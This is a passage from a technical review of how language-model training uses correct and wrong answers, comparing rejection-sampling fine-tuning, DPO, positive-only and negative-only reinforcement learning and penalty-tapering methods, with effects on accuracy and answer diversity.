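In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues tried to separate the effects of fresh sampling and the negative gradient. They studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. In their simplest problem, a policy writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is known exactly. Training on the best of several recorded answers worked moderately well. Using the same recorded data but adding a term that lowers the probability of rejected answers improved the result substantially and matched a method designed for preference pairs.

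They then rewarded language models for the length of their answers. When the best answers were very short, and therefore rare under the starting policy, DPO did much better than fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. When the best answers were of average length, the two methods performed about equally. Fresh sampling also helped a great deal in the first case and very little in the second. Where good answers were rare, DPO on freshly sampled pairs learned faster and reached a better result than either fresh sampling or a negative gradient alone.

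Tajwar and colleagues also found that DPO improved models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters more than fine-tuning on preferred answers did, using two sets of real preference data. The models were fairly small, and the evaluation used another model instead of human judges. Still, Chaudhry's results two years later show the same pattern, with a large gap on problems the base model rarely solves and almost none on problems it usually solves.

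More recently, *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight answers to each of several thousand maths problems from the starting model, then trained it on either the correct answers alone or all of them. Average accuracy was higher with all the answers than with the correct ones alone, by 1.8 to 3.9 points in five of seven settings, 6.1 in another and 11.4 in the last. But the learning rate was five times higher in the success-only runs, which seriously confounds the comparison. In the setting with the 6.1-point gap, success-only training lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%, which could easily result from too high a learning rate.

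The formula for RIFT's loss gives another reason for doubt. To keep training stable, it penalises the probability of a wrong answer instead of the log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{correct}} \log \pi(y\mid x) \;+\; 0.2 \sum_{\text{wrong}} \pi(y\mid x)$$

This multiplies the gradient for each wrong answer by the answer's probability. A 300-token answer with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about $2\times10^{-14}$. If the code applies the formula to whole answers, as the paper writes it, the wrong answers have almost no influence. In the paper's test, changing the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 moved average accuracy only from 37.5% to 37.2%, as one would expect if the term did nothing. If the code instead applies the penalty to each token separately, the penalty would be much stronger, but the learning rates would still differ.

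The largest reported effect of removing a negative term comes from a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several steps. In *wd1*, Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025) gave each sampled answer a positive weight that grows exponentially with its advantage, and subtracted a second weight that grows as the advantage falls. They then removed the second weight. The table shows accuracy with answers of up to 256 tokens, for checkpoints from the first 5,000 training steps. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

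| Task | Before training | Positive weights only | Both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 6.7 | 6.7 | 25.2 |
| Countdown | 19.5 | 13.7 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.7 | 65.7 | 80.8 |
| MATH-500 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 34.4 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that penalising poor answers is important. But their version with only positive weights also trains the model on wrong answers, because the weights are exponential, so it is not success-only training. With 0/1 rewards and two successes in a group of eight, each success gets a weight of 0.238 and each failure gets 0.087, so the six failures together have 52% of the weight. Subtracting the second weight changes the coefficients to +0.183 for each success and −0.061 for each failure.

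The ablation shows that imitating failures is much worse than penalising them. A filter gives wrong answers a weight of zero, which falls between these two settings, and Tang and colleagues did not test it. Training with only the negative weight also failed on Sudoku, so the penalty had to be combined with training on successes.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that repeated rounds of filtered supervised fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and Countdown. Because the supervised method used both positive and negative samples, the result is evidence that a supervised loss can replace GRPO's, but it does not show that training on successes alone is enough.

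### The missing comparison

The most useful comparison for each of the four factors is:

| Factor | Comparison | Effect of the change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | Chaudhry: three rounds instead of one | +3.2 points | More samples and updates |
| Prompt selection | Chaudhry: curated instead of mixed problems, successes only | −2.7 points | Learning rate |
| Weight on hard prompts | Chen and colleagues: more weight on hard prompts | Higher accuracy | Only the weights |
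| Use of failures | Chen and colleagues: NFT instead of successes only | +3.4 and +6.4 points | Only the algorithm, by design |

None of these experiments varies the factors together. The missing comparison needs two runs. The first would train only on successes, draw new samples before every update, and give each prompt the same share of the update as GRPO does. The second would be identical except for a negative gradient on the failures. Positive-Only Policy Optimization uses new samples, but its additional components make it hard to compare with GRPO. Chaudhry's problems would be a good test for the two runs, because GRPO's remaining lead of 7.7 points there could come from the failures or from refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three.

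Experiments should also vary the number of samples per prompt. With fresh samples and the same weight on each prompt, the updates with and without failures are equal on average, as the first section showed, and differ only in their noise. If noise is the main problem, the gap between the two runs should shrink as the groups grow from 8 answers to 64 or 128. If the gap persisted with large groups, that would mean the failures have an effect that the average update doesn't capture, such as preserving entropy over many updates.

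## Effects on answer diversity and on repeated attempts

Training on successes can narrow a model even after it has stopped making mistakes. Suppose a developer trains the four-answer policy for the prime question in rounds. In each round, the developer samples until five correct answers have come in, then fits the policy to those five exactly. The pass rate reaches 1 after the first round, so later rounds can't improve it. But they still change the balance between A and B, because a sample of five rarely has the same proportions as the policy that produced it:

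| Round | One possible run | Chance that B is gone | Chance that A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 A, 2 B | 8% | 1% |
| 2 | 4 A, 1 B | 19% | 6% |
| 3 | 4 A, 1 B | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 5 A | 35% | 17% |

After four rounds, about half of such runs have lost one of the two correct solutions. The loss is permanent, as with the two slot-machine arms in an earlier section. If the rounds continue, every run eventually loses one solution, B with probability 60% and A with probability 40%.

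Larger samples slow the loss of diversity. The chance that two answers from the policy differ falls by an average of 20% per round with five successes, but by only 1% with 100. Real training also slows the loss because it takes small steps instead of fitting each sample exactly. But a real prompt can have thousands of correct solutions, and developers often keep only a handful.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) measured a similar narrowing during ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Gemma-2-2B, using 100 of the model's solutions to each GSM8K test problem. As training went on, the model produced fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, and its solutions became more alike in meaning. It eventually put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning.

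### Why lost solutions matter for repeated attempts

On the prime question, losing B does not lower the chance of a correct answer, because A is always right. For one prompt with pass rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct answers, not on how it is spread among them.

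Narrowing can do harm on other prompts, because a model that has learned to rely on one approach may keep using it on problems where only another approach works. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, so its average pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@8 is 0.996. After narrowing, it solves one problem 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is still 0.5, but its pass@8 drops to 0.54. At large $k$, pass@k mainly measures how many problems a model can solve at all, so it is only an indirect measure of diversity.

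### Reinforcing only successes or only failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split reinforcement learning into two parts and trained models on each separately. They sampled eight answers per prompt from the current model, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Positive-only training made the correct answers more likely and ignored the wrong ones. Negative-only training made the wrong answers less likely and ignored the correct ones. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were:

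| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

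With one attempt, positive-only training did about as well as the other methods, and slightly better on the two competitions. But its advantage over the untrained model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. On MATH it was behind at four attempts (81.6 against 83.7), and by 5.7 points at 256. The MATH result is the most reliable, because the two competitions have so few problems. GRPO also lost some coverage on MATH and AMC23, so also training on failures reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

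Making wrong answers less likely is the same as making correct ones more likely, so with unlimited fresh samples, the update from correct answers and the update from wrong ones would point in the same direction for each prompt. The difference in these results must come from small samples and from practical details, such as making several updates per batch.

Small samples matter because a positive-only update on A lowers B's logit, as earlier sections showed. If the policy samples C, a negative-only update lowers C's logit by 0.40 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. A rises by 0.15 and B by 0.10, but the wrong answer D also rises by 0.15.

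When the model gets a prompt right every time, negative-only training makes no update, but positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever correct answers the model samples, which causes the drift in the first table. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of prompts answered correctly eight times out of eight rose fastest under positive-only training, so a growing part of its updates could only narrow the model's range of answers. Skipping such prompts would probably help, and it wouldn't require training on failures.

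They also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode switched off. The model can reason well with the mode on, so this tests whether training can bring out an existing ability. Negative-only training reached 94.0% on MATH with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, while GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. With thinking mode on, the model scores 94.5% and 97.8%. Positive-only training did not improve the model and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

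With negative-only training, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. Keeping the positive part at a tenth of its usual weight avoided the decline and gave the best or nearly the best result on MATH at every number of attempts.

### How far the result generalises

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split on three models, using DAPO as the method that trains on both kinds of answers. Positive-only training quickly lowered entropy and shortened answers, and its models reused the most word sequences from earlier correct answers. Negative-only training kept entropy high and lengthened answers, and its models produced the most new word sequences.

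The effect on performance depended on the model:

| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess | Reward fluctuated, and some answers became garbled |

Tang and colleagues conclude that negative-only training succeeds only on certain models. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it only matched DAPO's pass@32. This model had already been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer probably shifted that probability to other sensible answers. In a model with weaker mathematical reasoning, more of it can go to nonsense.

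Qwen3-8B-Base's guessing is a different failure from the loss of B. The model kept shortening its successful answers until it stated a result with no reasoning. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts lucky guesses, so positive-only training reinforces guessing.

The best mix on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct answers half the weight of wrong ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave them one-tenth. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same effects on entropy and length for Qwen3-8B in open-ended question answering, where positive-only training also improved the reward slowly.

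### When training on successes increases variety

Positive-only training doesn't always lower entropy. According to *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), reinforcing a likely token usually lowers the entropy at that position, while reinforcing an unlikely one can raise it. The same is true of whole answers in the running example. At the start, raising A's probability from 0.15 increases the policy's entropy, because most of the added probability comes from C. Once the policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, raising A further lowers the entropy.

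Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school maths problems, sampling eight answers per problem and fine-tuning on the shortest correct one. Over three training runs, this raised token entropy and increased the number of different final answers in 32 attempts by an average of 0.56. GRPO lowered entropy and reduced the number of different answers by 1.30. Fine-tuning probably increased diversity because the shortest correct answer is often unusual for the model, so training on it spreads probability out.

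Most of the extra variety was in the wrong answers. The success-only model's pass@1 on GSM8K was 57.1%, slightly below its starting level, while GRPO's was 63.4%. The two were almost equal with eight attempts (91.0% and 91.4%) and with 32 (97.2% and 96.9%). But Rath and colleagues also compared the correct solutions alone and found about 15% less variety in wording under GRPO, which pass@k did not show. The difference remained after they corrected for length.

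On the hardest MATH problems, success-only training lowered accuracy by 3 to 3.5 points from the untrained model's level at one, two and four attempts. Higher entropy therefore doesn't guarantee better coverage, and may only mean that the model has become less certain of the right answer.

### The filtered base model as a target

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) first decide what distribution a trained model should have. They choose the success-conditioned policy $\pi^{+}$, the base model with its wrong answers filtered out, which gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4. Among all policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence. In their view, the target itself therefore loses no diversity unnecessarily, and any unnecessary loss depends on how training approximates it.

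The forward KL divergence from the target to a trained policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{+}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Base-model answers that pass the verifier are samples from $\pi^{+}$, so the log-loss on them estimates the expectation. Since the constant doesn't depend on $\pi$, rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the forward KL. This divergence grows without limit if the policy drops an answer that the target includes, so in theory minimising it protects B.

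The protection fails when B is missing from the finite sample, or when the developer starts a new round by sampling from the updated model and filtering again. The new round replaces the original target with one that includes any drift that has already occurred.

A developer can sample from the current policy and still train towards the original target by giving each answer the weight $\pi^{+}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$. If the policy has drifted to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, A gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 and B gets 0.4/0.1 = 4, which pulls the policy back towards the original split of 0.6 to 0.4. Sampling from the current policy also wastes fewer attempts as the policy improves, and the new answers reduce overfitting. But the weights require the base model's probability for every sampled answer, and they can't restore an answer that the policy never samples.

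Reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{+})$, or something close to it. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, it minimises the reverse KL to a softened version of $\pi^{+}$ that still includes some wrong answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this target approaches $\pi^{+}$, but the pressure to match the relative proportions of the correct answers also weakens, and with no penalty the objective depends only on the pass rate.

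### What the choice of divergence changes

A family of measures called α-divergences runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. To see the difference, compare two imperfect policies. The broad one gives A 0.48 and B 0.32, and is wrong 20% of the time. The narrow one gives A 0.97 and B 0.01, and is wrong 2% of the time. Their distances from the target are:

| Policy | α = 0 (forward KL) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
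|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.22 | 0.42 | 2.02 |
| Narrow | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Under the forward KL, the broad policy is closer to the target because it keeps both solutions. At α = 0.9, the narrow policy is closer because it makes fewer mistakes. The choice of divergence matters only when the policy can't match the target exactly, since every divergence is zero at an exact match.

α-DPG, a training method by Kruszewski and colleagues, gives each answer a reward of $(\pi^{+}/\pi)^{1-\alpha} - 1$, capped at 10. A low α gives rare correct answers a large bonus. Near α = 1, all correct answers receive almost the same reward, and the method behaves like REINFORCE. A wrong answer always gets −1. After the method subtracts the average reward of the other samples, wrong answers usually get a negative coefficient, so α-DPG is not positive-only. The experiments therefore test the choice of divergence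 and only indirectly support rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and tested it on 200 held-out problems. The last column measures how varied the model's choice of lemmas was, as an entropy:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
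| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Raising α improved precision and reduced coverage, as the theory predicts. With both GRPO and α = 0.999, many medium-difficulty problems became easy while others became unsolvable within 256 attempts, the same polarisation as in the two-problem example. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable.

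The differences among the broad methods are small. At 256 attempts, α = 0.25 beat GRPO with a strong KL penalty by three problems, each worth half a point, so a developer could get most of the gain in coverage from the penalty alone. The evidence also comes from one base model and one task, where a perfect checker makes it practical to pick one correct proof out of 256.

### Keeping variety without training on failures

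An entropy bonus is easy to add, but it doesn't distinguish between right and wrong answers. If the policy gives A 0.90, B 0.05, C 0.04 and D 0.01, the bonus raises the logit of B, the right answer, by 0.129 and that of C, a wrong one, by 0.112. Zhu and colleagues included a small bonus in all their runs, and positive-only training still lost entropy rapidly. A larger bonus might have preserved more entropy, but with a greater risk of promoting nonsense. In the MaxRL experiments on GSM8K, giving more weight to hard prompts improved coverage far more than adding an entropy bonus to GRPO did.

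Removing duplicates stops a common solution from gaining weight just because the model produces it often. If the developer in the first example kept only one copy of A and one of B before every fit, the chance of losing one of them within four rounds would fall from 52% to 25%. Removing duplicates works well when the copies are identical, but real solutions usually differ in wording, so the developer has to decide which differences make two solutions distinct.

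*MusaCoder* (2026) reports on training a model to write code for graphics processors. When the developers kept only one correct program per prompt, entropy fell to about a tenth of its previous level and the model copied a few common templates. They then grouped all the correct programs by similarity and chose representatives from each group, with a limit of four to eight per prompt. *MusaCoder* reports that this reduced the collapse and left enough variety for later reinforcement learning. Rath and colleagues also kept one answer per prompt but saw entropy rise, so the number of answers kept evidently doesn't determine by itself whether entropy rises or falls.

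Mixing in successes from the base model can restore a solution that has disappeared, which caps and duplicate removal can't do. If B has vanished and a fifth of the successes come from the base model on average, B has a 34% chance of reappearing in the next sample of five. The closest experimental evidence comes from KL penalties that keep the policy near its starting point. The strong penalty preserved coverage in the Lean experiments. A penalty that Rath and colleagues added to success-only training changed almost nothing, but their model had not lost entropy in the first place.

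Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint can also bring back some of the older model. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of the weight-ensembling work, this restored diversity after supervised fine-tuning and improved both pass@1 and pass@k. It needs no new samples or verifier.

Developers can also put more weight on the unlikely tokens in correct answers. Tang and colleagues doubled this weight at the start of training, then gradually reduced it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 50.8% with the weights on wrong answers unchanged. But the method still trained on those wrong answers, and the scores come from checkpoints chosen for their benchmark results. Dynamic Fine-Tuning puts less weight on unlikely tokens, so it probably reduces answer diversity further.

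### Varying the samples themselves

A developer can also make the sampling more varied, whereas the remedies so far work with whatever answers the model produces. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) adds random vectors to the model's input so that repeated attempts differ more. On about 33,000 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved at most once in four attempts, this method produced correct answers to more problems than ordinary sampling did. A model fine-tuned on those answers was 1.66 points more accurate than one fine-tuned on correct answers from ordinary sampling.

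Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, reported a much larger gain on hard programming problems, which the starting model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to list several approaches to a problem, then had it write a solution using each one. The fine-tuned models saw only the problem and the solution, without the instruction to use a particular approach. Average scores on hard problems from two held-out benchmarks were:

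| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem, correct only | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 64 ordinary samples at a higher temperature, correct only | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 4 listed approaches per problem, correct only | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| 4 listed approaches per problem, wrong only | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

Four varied attempts were more useful than 64 ordinary ones, even when the ordinary ones were sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Part of the advantage remained after later reinforcement learning. The model trained on listed approaches ended with a pass@64 of 16.0%, compared with 10.9% for the model trained on four ordinary samples and 11.4% for the untrained model. But the model trained on listed approaches had started at 17.5%, so reinforcement learning reduced its coverage somewhat.

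The last row of the table is surprising because this model learned to imitate programs that failed their tests. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the two. Most attempts at these problems fail, so the wrong-only set was probably much larger than the sets of ordinary successes. A failed program can also contain a sound approach with a small error. Filtering for correctness still helped when the approaches were equally varied, raising pass@64 from 14.8% to 17.5%.

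## What a small number of wrong answers adds, and how to use them stably

In the experiment at the end of the previous section, a model improved by imitating failed programs. Developers more often use wrong answers to teach a model what to avoid, and a few hundred can change its accuracy considerably. But repeatedly penalising the same wrong answers can wreck a model, so most methods that use them limit the penalty.

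### A few hundred wrong answers

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret isolated the effect of wrong answers by training a separate model on them. They started from Mistral-7B and used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on questions paired with their right answers.
2. They fine-tuned a second copy on questions paired with a wrong option, chosen at random.
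3. For each option of a test question, they subtracted its log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first, and chose the option with the highest difference.

The base model scored 60.0%, the first copy alone 66.3% and the combination 81.2%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a short text, the corresponding scores were 83.2%, 84.7% and 96.3%.

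Most of the gain on ARC came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which takes only eight more updates, added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. A similar jump occurred when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first copy with the untrained base model, so the method needed no right answers. They conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge, because a few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed to answer the test questions.

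Bayes' rule helps to explain why wrong answers can be enough. Suppose the second copy has learned exactly how the base model $\pi$ behaves when it fails, $\pi^{-}$. With pass rate $p$,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{-}(y\mid x)} = \frac{1-p}{P(\text{wrong}\mid y, x)}$$

Ranking answers by this ratio therefore ranks them by how likely they are to be right. In the prime-sum example, the ratio is 0.75 for both C (0.60/0.8) and D (0.15/0.2) but infinite for A and B, so A and B rank above C even though the base model prefers C.

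The same argument weakens the comparison with positive-only training. Dividing the success-conditioned policy by the base model gives $P(\text{right}\mid y, x)/p$, which produces the same ranking. But Hamdan and Yuret scored the positive-only model by its likelihood alone, so their comparison changed both the training data and the scoring rule.

Another result suggests that the scoring rule matters. Accuracy reached 70% even when the wrong answers came from an unrelated data set, such as "is playing the piano" for a question about chemical compounds. Such answers contain no information about common mistakes in science. The division may have helped by cancelling out whatever makes some wording likely in general. Plausible wrong answers from the same question added about another 11 points, which is better evidence that the content of wrong answers matters.

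Training only on right answers made them more likely but barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Because a real network uses the same parameters for all answers, training on a right answer can also make a plausible wrong one with similar wording more likely. The copy trained on wrong answers separated right answers from wrong ones better. It also made right answers less likely, although it had seen none during fine-tuning.

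All these tests use multiple-choice questions, and a pair of models scored this way can't easily generate text. The same exam writers wrote the wrong options for both training and testing, so the second copy may partly have learned what those writers' wrong options look like.

### Making more plausible mistakes

If plausible mistakes are the most useful, a developer may want to produce them deliberately. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this by rewarding it most for wrong final answers with well-formatted, convincing reasoning. A second model, trained to recognise good solutions, judged how convincing the reasoning was.

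They then used the results in DPO, with a target model's own correct answers as the preferred ones and the manufactured mistakes as the rejected ones. The target models had already gone through reinforcement learning. Their average scores on seven benchmarks were:

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 37.9 | 31.9 | 23.4 |
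| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 38.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO with plausible wrong answers | 39.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

Training on plausible mistakes gave better results than training on ordinary ones for all three models, but the gain over no further training was less than 0.6 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain came entirely from ARC, and scores on the other benchmarks fell on average. The models had already learned from their own failures during reinforcement learning, which may have left little to gain. The more useful finding is that training on ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse.

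### Good steps in wrong solutions

Penalising a whole answer can also discourage the correct reasoning in it. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a wrong solution to a problem asking for the sum of the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. At one point the solution adds the 14 numbers one by one and gets the right total, 2107. But it also miscalculates 105 + 196 as 299, which leads to its wrong final answer, 2093. A verifier that checks only the final answer rejects the correct addition along with the error.

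Yang and colleagues tested how much a model can learn by imitating wrong solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers and, separately, on 19,000 solutions with right answers to the same questions. The model trained on wrong solutions scored 41.7% on AIME 2024 and 34.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 52.8% and 39.4% for the model trained on right ones. The standard instruction-tuned version scored 10.0% and 13.3%. Measured from those scores, training on wrong solutions gave about three quarters of the improvement that training on right ones did. The solutions came from a public DeepSeek-R1 data set, so both models probably learned mainly how to write long reasoning with checks and corrections.

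Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Mistakes* that adding wrong solutions to the right ones in SFT improved performance outside the training domain. They attribute this partly to the valid intermediate steps in the wrong solutions, and also found that the wrong solutions reduced overfitting and raised the model's entropy by 36% at test time. But average scores fell on all three models when the same approach was used after reinforcement learning (second row of the table above). Imitating wrong solutions seems most useful when a model still has to learn the general form of good reasoning.

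A developer can also separate the correct steps in a wrong answer from the incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues split wrong solutions into steps and counted a step as correct only if two automatic judges agreed. Correct steps contained 26 million of the 118 million tokens. Halving the penalty on those tokens raised the average score on four benchmarks from 67.4 to 68.5.

### Why penalties have no natural limit

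As the section on filtering explained, training can raise $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ only to 0 for a right answer, but can lower it without limit for a wrong one. In the prime-sum example, raising the probability of A from 0.15 to 1 improves the objective by 1.9, while lowering that of C from 0.60 to 0.01 improves it by 4.1. Lowering C from 0.01 to one in a million adds another 9.2, although this removes less than one percentage point of error. An optimiser can therefore keep improving the objective long after the mistake has become too rare to matter.

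This problem largely corrects itself when the wrong answers are freshly sampled from the model. A penalty lowers the logit of a sampled wrong answer by $1-\pi$, but the model samples that answer with probability $\pi$, so the average push is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which shrinks as the answer becomes rare. In a fixed data set, C appears just as often even after the model has made it unlikely, and each appearance still lowers its logit by nearly 1.

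This would be harmless if every answer had its own logit, because C's probability could stay near zero. But in a network, the same parameters produce all the answers, so changes that continue without limit also affect the good answers. Penalties can also have side effects far from the training task, such as the loss of refusals after preference training, which the next section covers.

Le Roux and colleagues showed the collapse on GSM8K. They sampled 16 solutions per training problem from Llama 3 8B, labelled them +1 or −1, and trained on them for a single pass. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end the model's answers were overwhelmingly degenerate, lacking even the phrase that introduces the final answer. PPO avoided the collapse but made little progress, because it ignores samples once their probabilities have changed too much.

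Comparing answers doesn't remove the risk either. Le Roux and colleagues note that DPO's objective can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, which should balance the upward and downward pushes on the answers' probabilities. But *ASymPO* (2026) reports that this balance can break down and make training unstable when training is asynchronous and the samples' probabilities under the model that produced them are unavailable.

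### Tapering the penalty

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, weakens the penalty as a wrong answer becomes less likely. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data, the update is

$$\sum_{\text{right}} \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong}} \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\,1\right)\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Right answers get an ordinary SFT update. A wrong answer gets the full penalty at first, but once the probability of C has fallen from 0.60 to 0.06, its penalty has a tenth of the original weight. Below the starting probability, this is the same as minimising $\pi/\mu$, which can't go below zero.

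The taper takes effect quickly for long answers. If the average log-probability of a 500-token answer falls by 0.01 per token, the ratio is $e^{-5}$, or less than 1%, so TOPR may stop penalising a long wrong answer after a small change.

On GSM8K, TOPR was stable and reached substantially higher accuracy than training on the right answers alone. The wrong answers helped most on problems the model had rarely or never solved. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy.

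Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between right and wrong answers. A baseline $c$ gives right answers a weight of $1-c$ and wrong ones a weight of $1+c$, so $c=-1$ discards the wrong answers. TOPR did best when right answers had 10% to 20% of the total weight, and accuracy fell markedly when they had more than half.

A related data selection method keeps one right answer per problem and fills the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Over several rounds of sampling on GSM8K, this reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, when right answers were still scarce.

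### Moving the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler update, in which the coefficient of every sampled answer is its reward minus an adjustable baseline $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

With 0/1 rewards, right answers get $1-V$ and wrong ones get $-V$. At $V=0$, this is success-only training. A negative $V$ also makes the model imitate wrong answers, and a positive $V$ penalises them. The table shows where the prime-sum policy ends up if training continues on data from the starting policy, with one free logit per answer:

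| V | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Success-only training already removes every mistake here, so a penalty only reduces B. The two levers from the section on filtering show the benefit. After one round of success-only training, a third of the pulls still go to the worse lever, which fails half the time. With $V=0.5$, the failed pulls of the worse lever exactly cancel its successful ones, and the fitted policy always pulls the better lever.

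Arnal and colleagues proved that the method improves the policy when $V$ is below the expected reward. With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of $p$, the condition $V<p$ is the same as $(1-V)p > V(1-p)$, so the guarantee requires right answers to have more total weight than wrong ones. That seems to conflict with TOPR, which did best when wrong answers had most of the weight. The results probably differ because TOPR's penalties taper off and this method's don't. For any positive $V$, the logits of C and D keep falling even after the probabilities in the table have settled, so long training on fixed data is still dangerous despite the guarantee.

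Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi$ to the update for every sampled answer. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) identifies this term as imitation of the older model that produced the data. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret it as pessimism, the principle of being cautious where there is little data. Their analysis also includes a KL penalty. With the average as the baseline, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the learner might choose, but with a lower baseline the data only need to cover the policy the learner is compared with.

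The gains in practice are uneven. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an off-policy test in which Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored 9.0 points higher on MATH-500 but lower on all three competition benchmarks.

### Subtracting the failures
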